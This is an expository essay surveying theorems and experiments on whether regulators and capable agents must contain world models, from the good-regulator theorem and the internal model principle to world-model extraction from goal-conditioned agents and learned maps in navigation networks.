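**The system never leaves R if and only if ψ is consistent.** Suppose the system never leaves R, and take any y′ in update(ψ(x), r(x), s). Some y in ψ(x) leads to y′ and gives the reading s. Since (x, y) is in R, the next pair, (u(x, s), y′), is also in R, so y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). Hence ψ is consistent. Conversely, suppose ψ is consistent, take any pair (x, y) in R, and let it lead to y′ with reading s. Then y′ is in update(ψ(x), r(x), s), so by consistency it is in ψ(u(x, s)). The next pair is therefore in R.

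**Non-empty corresponds to non-empty.** R contains a pair exactly when some ψ(x) contains a state.

The goals are satisfied when R lies in the good set G, which happens exactly when, for every x, all the states in ψ(x) are good.

The proof is short because, as Virgo and colleagues write, the belief map is the regulating set "in disguise". One could object, as with Wonham's result, that the assumptions contain the conclusion, but this theorem assumes far less. It also excludes the backwards thermostat, which heats when the room is hot and was a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. That thermostat has no regulating set, so no observer can give it beliefs about its actual room that are consistent, non-empty and always satisfied.

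### A thermostat with two beliefs

Suppose that the good temperatures are 19, 20 and 21 °C, and that a thermostat has two states. In the state "on" it warms the room by one degree per step, and in the state "off" the room cools by one degree per step. After each step it reads the new temperature. At 21 or more it switches off, at 19 or less it switches on, and at 20 it stays as it is. There are six pairs with a good temperature:

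| State and temperature | Next temperature | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| on, 19 | 20 | on |
| on, 20 | 21 | off |
| off, 21 | 20 | off |
| off, 20 | 19 | on |
| on, 21 | 22 | off |
| off, 19 | 18 | on |

The first four pairs form a cycle, and the last two lead out of the good set. The regulating set must therefore be the first four pairs. This set determines the belief map, in which "on" means "19 or 20" and "off" means "20 or 21".

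The map is consistent. The state "on" means that the room is at 19 or 20, so after heating it will be at 20 or 21. If the thermostat then reads 20, it stays on, and its belief becomes "19 or 20", which is true but vaguer than the reading. If it reads 21, it switches off, which means "20 or 21". The same reasoning applies in reverse to the state "off". The forgetting step is essential because the thermostat gets an exact temperature at every step but cannot store it with only two states.

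The beliefs also make sense of the actions. Heating is safe at 19 or 20 but would be a mistake at 21. "On" excludes 21 for that reason, not because the device has a separate record of which temperatures are possible.

An observer would assign the same thermostat different beliefs in a different room. Suppose a draught removes an extra degree per step. The temperature now stays constant with the heating on and falls by two degrees per step with it off. The largest regulating set contains "on" with 19, 20 or 21 and "off" with 21. So "on" now means "19, 20 or 21" and "off" means "exactly 21", although nothing inside the thermostat has changed. There are also smaller regulating sets. The pair of "on" and 20 repeats forever, so an observer could use it alone and read "on" as "exactly 20".

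An observer may even attribute a false model to the device. Virgo and colleagues allow the modelled environment to differ from the real one, for instance when an animal is away from its natural habitat. Suppose the thermostat is in the draughty room at a constant 20 degrees, and an observer interprets it using the model of the room without a draught. "On" means "19 or 20", and the device heats and reads 20. In that model, the temperature must have been 19 and has now risen. The interpreted thermostat does not retain this inference, so the same thing happens at the next step, and no reading ever contradicts the false model.

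### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop holds a door open by being there. It has one state, one action and one sensor reading, whatever the environment does. By the theorem it is a good regulator, and an observer can interpret it as having a model. Its single state then represents an unchanging belief that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set R, such as the set of all situations in which the door is open and the wind is too weak to move it. Virgo and colleagues reason that if the environment is in R now, it will be in R at the next step, so the same belief is still justified. The observer's model of the environment can be as elaborate as the observer likes, with gusts, footsteps and the time of day, but the doorstop's state does not vary with any of these. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and say that taking it seriously isn't necessarily a good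 idea.

They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. Each new piece of evidence changes the detective's state and which questions come next. They expect the theorem's belief map to reflect what the detective actually knows about the case, and describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment.

A small example shows where this difference comes from, and that the theorem alone does not guarantee it. Suppose that one of three people, A, B or C, committed a crime, and that a detective does well if every accusation is correct. One detective asks each suspect for an alibi and accuses the only suspect who lacks one. After the detective clears A, the belief map gives "B or C", and after the detective also clears B, it gives "C". Another detective always accuses A without asking anyone. This detective is also a good regulator by the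 definition, because there is a regulating set in which A is guilty. The theorem assigns this second detective a constant and confident belief that A did it. If we require success whoever the culprit is, only the first detective passes. The accusation must then match the culprit, so the belief at the moment of accusation has to differ depending on who is guilty.

Non-trivial beliefs therefore arise, as in the law of requisite variety, because the device must succeed from many starting points that call for different responses. A theorem that requires success from only one starting point cannot show that the device has such beliefs.

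Braitenberg's vehicle falls between the doorstop and the detective. In this framework a device's action depends on its state, so the vehicle's state must hold the latest pair of readings until the wheels have responded. An observer can read "6 on the left, 4 on the right" as "the lamp is ahead and to the left". This belief changes with the world and matches what the wheels do, but the next readings replace it entirely, so the vehicle never combines evidence as the detective does. Watt's governor can be read in a similar way. If the speed can change by at most 1% before the arms catch up, the arm angle that goes with 100 turns a minute can be read as "the speed is between 99 and 101". The lag, which van Gelder used as an argument against representation, only makes the belief less precise.

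Because of these examples, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should begin by building a model. If a doorstop satisfies the new theorem, someone who wants to hold a door open has no reason to model the door first.

### Beliefs from the internal model principle

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, connected control theory's models with beliefs under much stronger assumptions. It defines a model as a mapping from the states of a system onto the states of a simpler one, with the mapping still holding as both systems change. Faustino's even-odd controller, whose states stay matched to those of a robot moving along the whole numbers, is a model in this sense.

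Reading the mapping backwards gives the beliefs. The state "even" stands for every even position, and after one step "odd" stands for every odd one. These beliefs are special because they never overlap (each position has only one label) and because observations make no difference to them. Even if an observation reveals that the robot was at position 4, the interpreted device concludes only that the robot is now at some odd position, which it would have concluded anyway.

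The thermostat with two beliefs has neither feature. The temperature 20 belongs to both "on" and "off", and whether the thermostat switches depends on the reading. It therefore has no model in the sense of the earlier paper, which also shows why Wonham's theorem does not cover it.

The difference comes from the assumptions. Like Wonham, the earlier paper requires that the system reach the good states from every starting point and that the controller then run on its own. It also assumes that the controller receives the complete state of the plant. It describes Wonham's requirement of exactly one joint state for each state of the environment as hard to motivate. Without that requirement, one can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself.

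Virgo and colleagues describe their 2025 theorem as simpler and stronger, and it does cover devices that sense only part of their environment. But the older requirement to succeed from every starting point can rule out some arbitrary interpretations. Suppose a clock on the doorstop shows white and black in alternate steps while the environment alternates between day and night, and the door stays open throughout. One observer can choose the regulating set in which white goes with day and read "white" as "it is day". Another can choose the set in which white goes with night, and a third can include all four combinations, so that white means "day or night". All three interpretations satisfy the 2025 theorem. The earlier paper requires a set that the system reaches from every start, and only the set of all four combinations qualifies, since a clock that starts out of step stays out of step. The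 earlier paper counts the resulting model as trivial too, because the clock and the daylight run independently and knowing one reveals nothing about the other.

### What the observer supplies

On this theory a device has a model only relative to an observer's choices. The observer decides which part of the world is the device and where its boundary lies, what counts as good, and which regulating set explains its success. Usually the observer also chooses an environment to use as the model. Virgo and colleagues follow Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which one treats a thing as if it had beliefs and goals. They add that these choices are not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the device and its surroundings. For example, no stance that keeps the actual room and the actual goal will make the backwards thermostat a good regulator.

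Wonham similarly conceded that the environment in the internal model principle is a "convenient fiction" by which a designer specifies the disturbances that the controller has to defeat. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) reinterprets the governor in terms of active inference, an account of living things as systems that act to make their predictions come true. Van Gelder chose the governor because it seemed to contain no representations, but it now has a description in terms of prediction as well, and its arms move the same way under either description.

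The beliefs that an observer attributes to a device also combine what it has evidence of with what must be true for it to keep succeeding, which people normally keep apart. Suppose that a lizard moves into the shade whenever its body gets too warm, and that the good set contains every situation in which its body temperature is healthy. If no shade were within reach, the lizard would overheat, so the regulating set excludes that situation, and "warm" means, among other things, "there is shade nearby". The belief map is the same whether the lizard has seen the shade or simply lives in a place where there is always some. This follows from letting an animal regulate itself, which is otherwise one of the theory's attractions, and it means that an organism that keeps itself alive has a model of its surroundings as well as its body.

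Virgo and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible division into device and environment, together with every possible goal. One could also score interpretations numerically, or look for biological reasons to prefer some goals, for instance by letting the good set contain all the states in which the organism still exists. They develop none of these ideas, and they say that much remains to be worked out about triviality.

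The obvious scores give poor results for some of the examples above. Counting the different beliefs gives 2 for the thermostat, but also for the doorstop with a clock if the observer picks a regulating set in which the colours match day and night. Measuring how much information the device's state carries about the environment has the same problem, since the clock then identifies day and night perfectly. A score could require that sensor readings affect the device's state, which rules out the clock and keeps the thermostat, the vehicle and the first detective. But this would also rule out the counter beside the factory, which moves through its cycle without using the readings as long as the room is comfortable, and its model is one of the more convincing in this debate. To include it, the score would have to depend on what the counter does when it is out of step, which is outside the regulating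 set that defines its beliefs.

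## What a capable agent's choices reveal about its environment

An observer can attribute many different beliefs to a doorstop or a thermostat, because such a device has to succeed at only one task, and only from some starting point. The observer has less freedom with an agent that does well at many tasks, or at one task under many conditions. That agent's choices depend on facts about its environment, and an observer who sees enough choices can calculate those facts. Since 2024 researchers have proved several theorems of this kind. They assume good performance across many tasks instead of perfect performance at one, and they show how to recover the environment's actual probabilities to within a stated error.

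### One decision under many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision. A *causal model* describes the agent's environment with a graph, whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The agent may observe some of the variables or none. A known utility function scores its decision.

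Suppose that an agent in a windowless room guesses whether it is raining, and scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The only other variable is whether the pavement outside is wet. In 100 typical days, the combinations occur this often:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement wet | 24 | 8 |
| Pavement dry | 6 | 62 |

It rains on 30% of all days and on 75% of days when the pavement is wet. These figures alone don't show whether rain causes wet pavement or wet pavement causes rain, because a causal graph with the arrow in either direction can produce them.

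Richens and Everitt then change the environment with *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable. Such an intervention can fix the variable's value, add a constant to it or, if the variable has two values, swap them. They also allow mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. The agent is told which change has occurred and decides accordingly.

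Suppose someone hoses down the pavement every day. If rain wets pavements, the hosing doesn't affect the weather, so the chance of rain is still 0.3 and the best guess is "no rain". If wet pavements brought rain, the chance would be 0.75 and the best guess would be "rain". An optimal agent's guess therefore shows whether rain causes wet pavements or wet pavements cause rain.

To get the number as well, use a mixture. With probability q somebody makes it rain, and otherwise somebody hoses the pavement. If p is the chance of rain after hosing, the overall chance of rain is q + (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes to "rain" when this passes one half. With p = 0.3, the change comes at q = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. An outsider who doesn't know p can raise q gradually, note where the agent's guess changes, and calculate

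p = (0.5 − q)/(1 − q) = 0.3.

The general proof works the same way. It identifies the mixtures at which the optimal decision changes and shows that together they determine the graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility.

The theorem requires that the decision not affect the variables that influence the utility, just as a guess about the weather doesn't affect the weather. It also requires that the best decision depend on the probabilities, which rules out an agent with one option that is always best. Even then, there are exceptions in finely tuned environments. If a variable changes only how widely another one varies, and never the expected utility, its effect cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

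The theorem doesn't require a perfect agent. The agent's *regret*, δ, is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible. With δ = 0.05, the agent may guess either way while the chance of rain is between 0.475 and 0.525. Its guess may then change anywhere from q = 0.25 to q = 0.32, so the estimate of p lies between 0.26 and 0.33. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the estimate grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, though the recovered graph may lack arrows for weak effects. They also demonstrated the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables.

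Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can calculate good decisions for all these changes, and for other utility functions on the same variables. Richens and Everitt conclude that a causal model is both necessary and sufficient for adapting to these changes.

These conditions are demanding, because the set of changes must include changes to variables the agent never observes, and the agent must know which change has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that doesn't know which change has occurred, so it keeps probabilities for the possible changes as well as for the state of the world. But that planner starts with a causal model, so the paper shows how to use such a model, not whether one is necessary.

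The condition on the decision matters more for regulators. A thermostat's action changes the room it regulates, so the 2024 theorem does not cover it. A follow-up paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, addresses mediation, the case in which the decision affects the environment. The better-known theorem about agents that act on their surroundings varies the goal instead of the world.

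### Goals, depth and failure rate

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, concerns an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment with finitely many states and always sees the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p. Every state can be reached from every other, and the agent has at least two actions.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. One can put goals in sequence and join sequences with "or". The *depth* of a sequence is the number of goals in it. A cleaning robot might aim to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or to clean the two rooms in the opposite order and then return. This goal has a depth of 3.

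A *goal-conditioned agent* is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. For example, if the best possible robot succeeds at such a goal half the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 must succeed at least 40% of the time. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works or whether its preferences are consistent.

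The theorem states that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate of every transition probability, with

error ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Together the estimates form a *world model* in the reinforcement-learning sense, a predictor of the next state.

### A lever that works three times in ten

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and that the outsider doesn't know this number. The outsider gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

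- turn left first, then pull the lever ten times, with the door opening at most k times; or
- turn right first, then pull the lever ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

The first turn commits the agent to one alternative. After that, it can't influence how often the door opens, and its route doesn't matter because it can always get back to the lever and has unlimited time. Its chance of success is therefore the chance that an event with probability 0.3 happens at most k times in ten tries, or more than k times, depending on which alternative it chose.

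| k | At most k | More than k | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | at most k |

An optimal agent turns right for k = 0, 1 and 2 and left from k = 3 onward. The outsider divides the switching point, 3, by the number of tries, 10, and gets 0.3. This estimate is exact only by luck, because an optimal agent would switch at 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.355. The published algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point before dividing, which gives 0.25, slightly outside that range. With 1,000 tries, the subtraction changes the estimate by only 0.0005.

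An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative when the two are close. At k = 2 the worse one is about 62% as good as the better one (0.38/0.62), so an agent may choose it only if its failure rate is at least 38%. At k = 3 the failure rate must be at least 46%. An agent with a failure rate of 30% therefore still has to switch at exactly 3.

The general bound follows in four steps. Let X be the number of times the door opens in N tries, and let k* be the smallest k for which the agent turns left.

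1. At k* − 1 the agent still turned right, aiming for at least k* openings. By its failure rate, P(X ≥ k*) is at least 1 − δ times P(X < k*). The two add up to 1, so P(X ≥ k*) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).
2. By the same reasoning at k*, P(X ≤ k*) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent both are at least one half, which makes k* the median of X.
3. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, X is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. With steps 1 and 2, this gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ), where t is the distance of k* from the mean.
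4. X has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing by N puts k*/N within √[p(1 − p)/(N(1 − δ))] of p.

N tries need a goal of depth 2N + 1, because each try takes two steps, getting to the lever and seeing the result, and the first turn adds one more. Putting this into step 4 gives the theorem. For the lever and a perfect agent, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.145 with 10 tries and 0.046 with 100. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one needs 1,000 tries to guarantee the same 0.046.

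The procedure reveals little about rare events. If the door opened once in a hundred pulls, an optimal agent would bet that it stays shut throughout any series of fewer than 69 pulls, so the estimate from these shorter goals would be zero. An agent that is competent only over short horizons may therefore lack a model of rare but important events, such as accidents.

### Agents that look one step ahead

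The bound gives no information for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure can do better. An agent that only has to bring about some state at the next step will choose a lever that opens the door with probability 0.3 over one that opens it with probability 0.2. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, so the choice doesn't reveal them.

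The choice doesn't even prove that the first lever is better, because the two might be equally good. If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so no record of an agent's one-step choices can rule out such an environment. The procedure for deeper goals avoids this problem because the outsider can vary k, comparing the same unknown probability with a different threshold each time. Wentworth's condition that a regulator must face a sufficiently varied set of tasks serves the same purpose.

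### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then queried the agents with goals of different depths and compared the extracted probabilities with the true ones. The table gives the average error for some combinations of training amount and goal depth.

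| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

If an action has five possible outcomes, their probabilities average 0.2, so an error of 0.17 makes the extracted model nearly useless and an error of 0.03 leaves it fairly good. Using deeper goals stops reducing the error after a depth of about 100. The remaining error presumably comes from the agents themselves, since 500 steps provide only about five observations for each combination of state and action.

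Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The extraction still worked, and its average error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the theorem. This is good evidence that the procedure works on agents that are competent only on average.

This experiment is much weaker evidence that capable agents in general contain models, because these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and chose the better alternative according to those estimates. The procedure recovered the estimates from the agents' choices alone, which shows that it correctly recovers a model when there is one. A test of the theorem's more surprising claim would use agents trained without any model.

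### Agents that choose at random

The 2025 theorem assumes a deterministic policy, but many trained agents sample their actions from a learned distribution. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between left and right for every k achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

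Below that limit, the outsider looks for the k at which the agent starts to turn left more often than right. Randomness makes this switching point less precise. If δ is 0.2, the agent must turn left at least 57% of the time at k = 3, but at k = 2 it need only turn right 47% of the time. It may therefore switch at 2 or at 3, whereas a deterministic agent with the same failure rate could only switch at 3. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but with a larger constant. Cifuentes compares this with randomized algorithms, which often require less understanding of a problem than the best deterministic ones.

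Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most three openings in ten pulls" covers 176 different sequences of results, and the two alternatives together cover all 1,024. The outsider can instead ask the agent to choose between two specific sequences, such as r openings in a row and ten failures in a row. With the lever, two openings in a row have a probability of 0.09, ten failures 0.028, and three openings 0.027, so an optimal agent prefers the openings when r is 2 and the failures when r is 3. These two choices put the probability of an opening between 0.245 and 0.302, a narrower range than the counting goals give. For a deterministic agent, the error falls as log N/N, much faster than 1/√N, and the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals.

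### Agents that see only part of the world

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it cannot see the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the same extraction works even for an agent that gets the same observation in every state. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. A blind agent that wanders at random will eventually find the lever and pull it, so wandering is as good as any other strategy. The agent needs knowledge only for its first turn, when it must know how often the lever works.

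The goals refer to the true state of the door, which the agent may never see. Cifuentes notes that the agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the lever. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to balance success against speed, because wandering would no longer be optimal.

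In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) instead defines the tasks by what the agent can observe. A *test* consists of a series of actions and a set of possible observations, for example "turn left at the end of the corridor and see the charger". The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, given everything it has observed so far. The two papers don't conflict, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. An agent that does well at Nayebi's bets needs to predict its observations but need not know the mechanism behind them.

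Nayebi's results also use average regret instead of the worst case. They rest on a simple formula. If a test succeeds with a probability that differs from one half by m, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its relative shortfall is

w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

When a test has a success probability of 0.8, an agent that makes the wrong bet a fraction w of the time falls short of optimal by 0.75w. If it falls at most 6% short, it makes the wrong bet at most 8% of the time. When the probability is 0.51, an agent that always bets wrong falls only about 4% short. An agent can therefore have low regret without knowing how to bet in close cases, as long as it usually bets correctly in clear ones.

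Even perfect betting does not reveal the probabilities, because an agent bets on success whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that some pairs of small environments have different probabilities but the same best bet for every test. The probabilities can be estimated by having the agent choose between the test and lotteries with known chances of winning, such as 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. If the test has a probability of 0.3, an optimal agent prefers it to the three worst of the ten lotteries, so the estimate is 3/10. With K lotteries and an average shortfall of δ, the average squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05.

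### What the agent must remember

The same formula leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a building shows which way the charger is, and the corridor beyond looks the same in either case. After one sign, turning left leads to the charger with probability 0.9, and after the other with probability 0.1. A robot that has forgotten the sign has to bet the same way in both situations, so it wins half its bets on average over the two. A robot that remembers wins 90%, so the one that forgot falls 44% short of that.

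Nayebi generalizes this into a lower bound on regret. The more often an agent's memory fails to distinguish histories that call for opposite, confident bets, the larger its regret must be, so an agent with low regret must usually tell them apart. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this one covers agents that are good but not optimal. Its conclusion is weaker, though, because the memory has to separate only histories that lead to clearly different bets, and it may store any amount of irrelevant detail. If two agents do nearly perfectly on the same tests and store no unnecessary distinctions, their memories correspond one-to-one.

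Nayebi derives further conclusions by choosing different tests. If the environment switches between regimes that reverse the best bet, an agent with low regret must keep track of the regime. Nayebi likens the variable that tracks the regime to an emotion because it affects behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about experience. The comparison is loose, since a heating controller that stores whether it is summer or winter would also qualify.

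In fully observed environments, Nayebi recovers the transition probabilities from the counting goals of the 2025 theorem, but bounds the agent's average regret instead of its worst-case regret. This assumption is more realistic, but the conclusion is weaker, because part of the error remains however long the goals are, whereas under a worst-case bound it shrinks to zero as they get longer. Suppose an agent treats a tenth of all transitions as impossible when they really have a probability of 0.3, and is right about the rest. With very long goals, it bets wrong on 30% of the thresholds for the misjudged transitions, so its average regret is about 0.03. The average error of the extracted model is also 0.03. An agent can therefore have low average regret and still be badly wrong about some transitions.

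### Causes that the choices leave open

An agent can know every transition probability and still lack the causal model of the 2024 theorem. Suppose an environment's state includes both the weather and the pavement. An agent that knows how likely each combination of the two is at the next step can pursue any sequence of goals optimally without knowing whether rain wets the pavement or wet pavement causes rain. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

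Questions about what would have happened under a different action are even harder to answer from an agent's choices. Suppose that patients recover with probability 0.6 if a doctor treats them and 0.3 if not. These probabilities are consistent with a world in which everyone who recovers without treatment would also have recovered with it, and with one in which none of them would have. Each policy has the same chance of success in both worlds, so an agent's choices cannot distinguish them. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities are generally not enough to answer such questions.

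### Is the model in the agent?

The extracted numbers come from the agent, not from the extraction procedure. The procedure supplies a list of states and actions, a set of carefully built goals, and the arithmetic that turns a switching point into a probability. These are the same for every agent and every environment, so they can't be the source of the 0.3. Applied to a capable agent in a building where the lever works seven times in ten, the same procedure would return 0.7. The agent must have had this information before the task began, because it commits itself with its first turn, before it has pulled the lever.

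A more serious objection is that most people mean more than information by a model. The agent could be a lookup table with one entry for each goal. For the lever and ten tries, the table would list "right" for k = 0, 1 and 2 and "left" for the other eight values. The table doesn't contain the number 0.3, though anyone can work it out by counting the entries. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, such a table needs 22,000 entries, while a model needs only 2,000 probabilities. A compact agent would have a reason to store the probabilities and calculate its choices, but the theorem doesn't require agents to be compact.

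Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their result is still much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because even a constant policy meets Conant and Ashby's definition of a model. A constant policy fails here, since an agent that always turned left would succeed 3% of the time at k = 0, where the best agent succeeds 97% of the time.

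They also distinguish their theorem from classical results such as Leonard Savage's, which shows that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs and desires. An observer may be able to find beliefs that fit even an agent that acts at random, but such a fit gives no information about the real environment. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent actually succeeds, which ties its choices to how the environment works. If one assumes instead that the agent does well according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, true or false. An agent that wrongly thought the lever worked half the time would switch at k = 5, and the outsider would estimate the lever's success rate as 0.5.

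### How well the assumptions fit real agents

One can still object that the goals are almost questions about the probabilities. Asking an agent to choose between "at most three" and "more than three" amounts to asking for the median, so an agent that chooses correctly has the knowledge being tested. Nayebi accepts a version of this point, and takes the main lesson to be that the only distinctions an agent has to represent are the ones its tasks test.

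How much we can learn about ordinary agents from the theorems then depends on whether ordinary tasks contain similar choices. Some do, such as the one Richens and colleagues describe, in which a maintenance robot can repair a machine itself or look for an engineer. The robot's choice shows which plan is more likely to succeed, and a large variety of such choices would narrow down the probabilities of the steps. Nobody has shown that any real agent's tasks are varied enough to determine those probabilities.

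Another difficulty is that the theorem as stated requires competence at every goal up to a certain depth, and the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with the depth. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small subset, about one goal per value of k for each transition, and that other subsets would probably also work. Even this subset is large in a realistic environment, with about 100 million goals for 1,000 states, ten actions and ten tries. An average bound helps because it tolerates failures on some goals.

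The goals also require an agent to commit itself at the start. Most practical tasks allow some experimenting first, as when a person pulls an unfamiliar lever a few times before betting on it. An agent that was good at experimenting could therefore do well at many tasks without starting with a model of the environment, and would build one as it went along. Richens and colleagues suggest that evolution might have forced animals to succeed at the first attempt, when failure could mean death. But their theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent death.

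It is also hard to check whether an agent meets the conditions in an environment that nobody has modelled. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one, and calculating that agent's performance requires the transition probabilities. The researchers knew these in the experiments because they had generated the environment themselves. Not knowing them would be a problem for one use that Richens and colleagues propose, which is to extract a model from an agent that understands its surroundings better than its supervisors do, and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe.

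They draw the broader conclusion that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. If a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, they argue, designers lose a main reason for avoiding explicit models, and the difficulty of modelling the real world limits how capable agents can become. The theorem supports the claim that the finished policy must contain a world model, but it doesn't compare how much training different methods need to produce one. A model-free method might still acquire the same information with less training.

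## What has been found inside trained agents

The theorems about general agents show that an agent's choices can encode its environment's probabilities, but they do not show whether the agent stores a model or works like a lookup table. Researchers can investigate this directly in a particular neural network because they can record and change any number inside it as it runs. They have done so with networks that had no built-in model and learned only to collect rewards or predict the next item in a sequence.

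### A test for a learned model

A neural network computes its output in layers, and its *activations* are the numbers that one layer passes to the next or that the network keeps in memory. Li and colleagues define a world model in terms of these activations. In their robot vacuum cleaner example, the activations between the camera image and the motor commands contain a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can compute the robot's position from them. Researchers have to decide beforehand which functions count as simple, because a complicated enough function could calculate the position from the camera image itself, and they would then learn nothing about the network.

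Li and colleagues call a model *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers it from the input. If a robot received its coordinates from a positioning beacon, finding them in its network's activations would not show that the network had computed them. They call a model *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output either. This excludes a position model in a network trained to report position. A model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. Changing the stored position should then change the motor commands to suit the new position.

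Researchers usually look for a model with a *linear probe*. They record the agent's activations in many situations, fit a weighted sum of them that predicts some fact about the world, such as a robot's position, and check the predictions on new situations. A successful probe is weak evidence of a model.

A probe may find a fact inside a network that was already easy to read from the input. Two successive positions of a pendulum nearly give its speed, so a probe that finds the speed inside a network that receives those positions has found nothing the network had to work out. Similarly, a table that counts which words occur near each other already contains a rough map of countries and their capitals, so geographical facts inside a language model may come from these word counts. Researchers can check for this by fitting the same probe to the raw input, or to an untrained network of the same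 design.

The network may also not use the fact, since a weighted sum of a layer's thousands of activations can often predict something that later layers never use. To rule this out, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Li and colleagues' example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at another value it wrote unfavourable ones. The unit does not determine the next character, so Li and colleagues count it as a causal but incomplete model of the reviewer's opinion.

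An intervention also needs a control condition, because a large enough change to the activations will usually alter the output somehow. The new behaviour should fit the edited fact, and random edits of the same size should rarely produce it.

This definition covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions. A vacuum cleaner that stored its position would meet the definition even if it could not predict where a left turn would take it.

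### Maps in the memories of blind agents

Some of the early evidence came from simulated robots that could not see. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a point such as "5 metres north, 2 metres west" in digital copies of real houses. At each step an agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. It had a general-purpose memory with no map-like structure, and it was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

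The agents reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never visited. Their paths scored 63% for efficiency, where 100% would mean always taking the shortest route. A hand-written program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even though it was given the direction to turn at each wall.

When Wijmans and colleagues limited the agents' memory to the current step, success fell to almost zero. Success improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps. A linear probe could detect from the memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the agent had just bumped into something, although the agent had no collision sensor. A separate network could draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The plan's overlap with the true one (the area shared by both divided by the area covered by either) was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the network used an untrained agent's memory.

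Wijmans and colleagues then took the final memory of an agent that had reached a goal and gave it to a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85% for efficiency, 13 points better than an agent that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. The transplanted memory was just as useful for the journey back.

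The transplant shows that the memory contains usable information about the house's layout. It is less clear that the first agent used this information as a map, because the second agent had been trained to read the first one's memory. The restriction experiment shows that the first agent needed information from its distant past, but does not show in what form the agent stored it.

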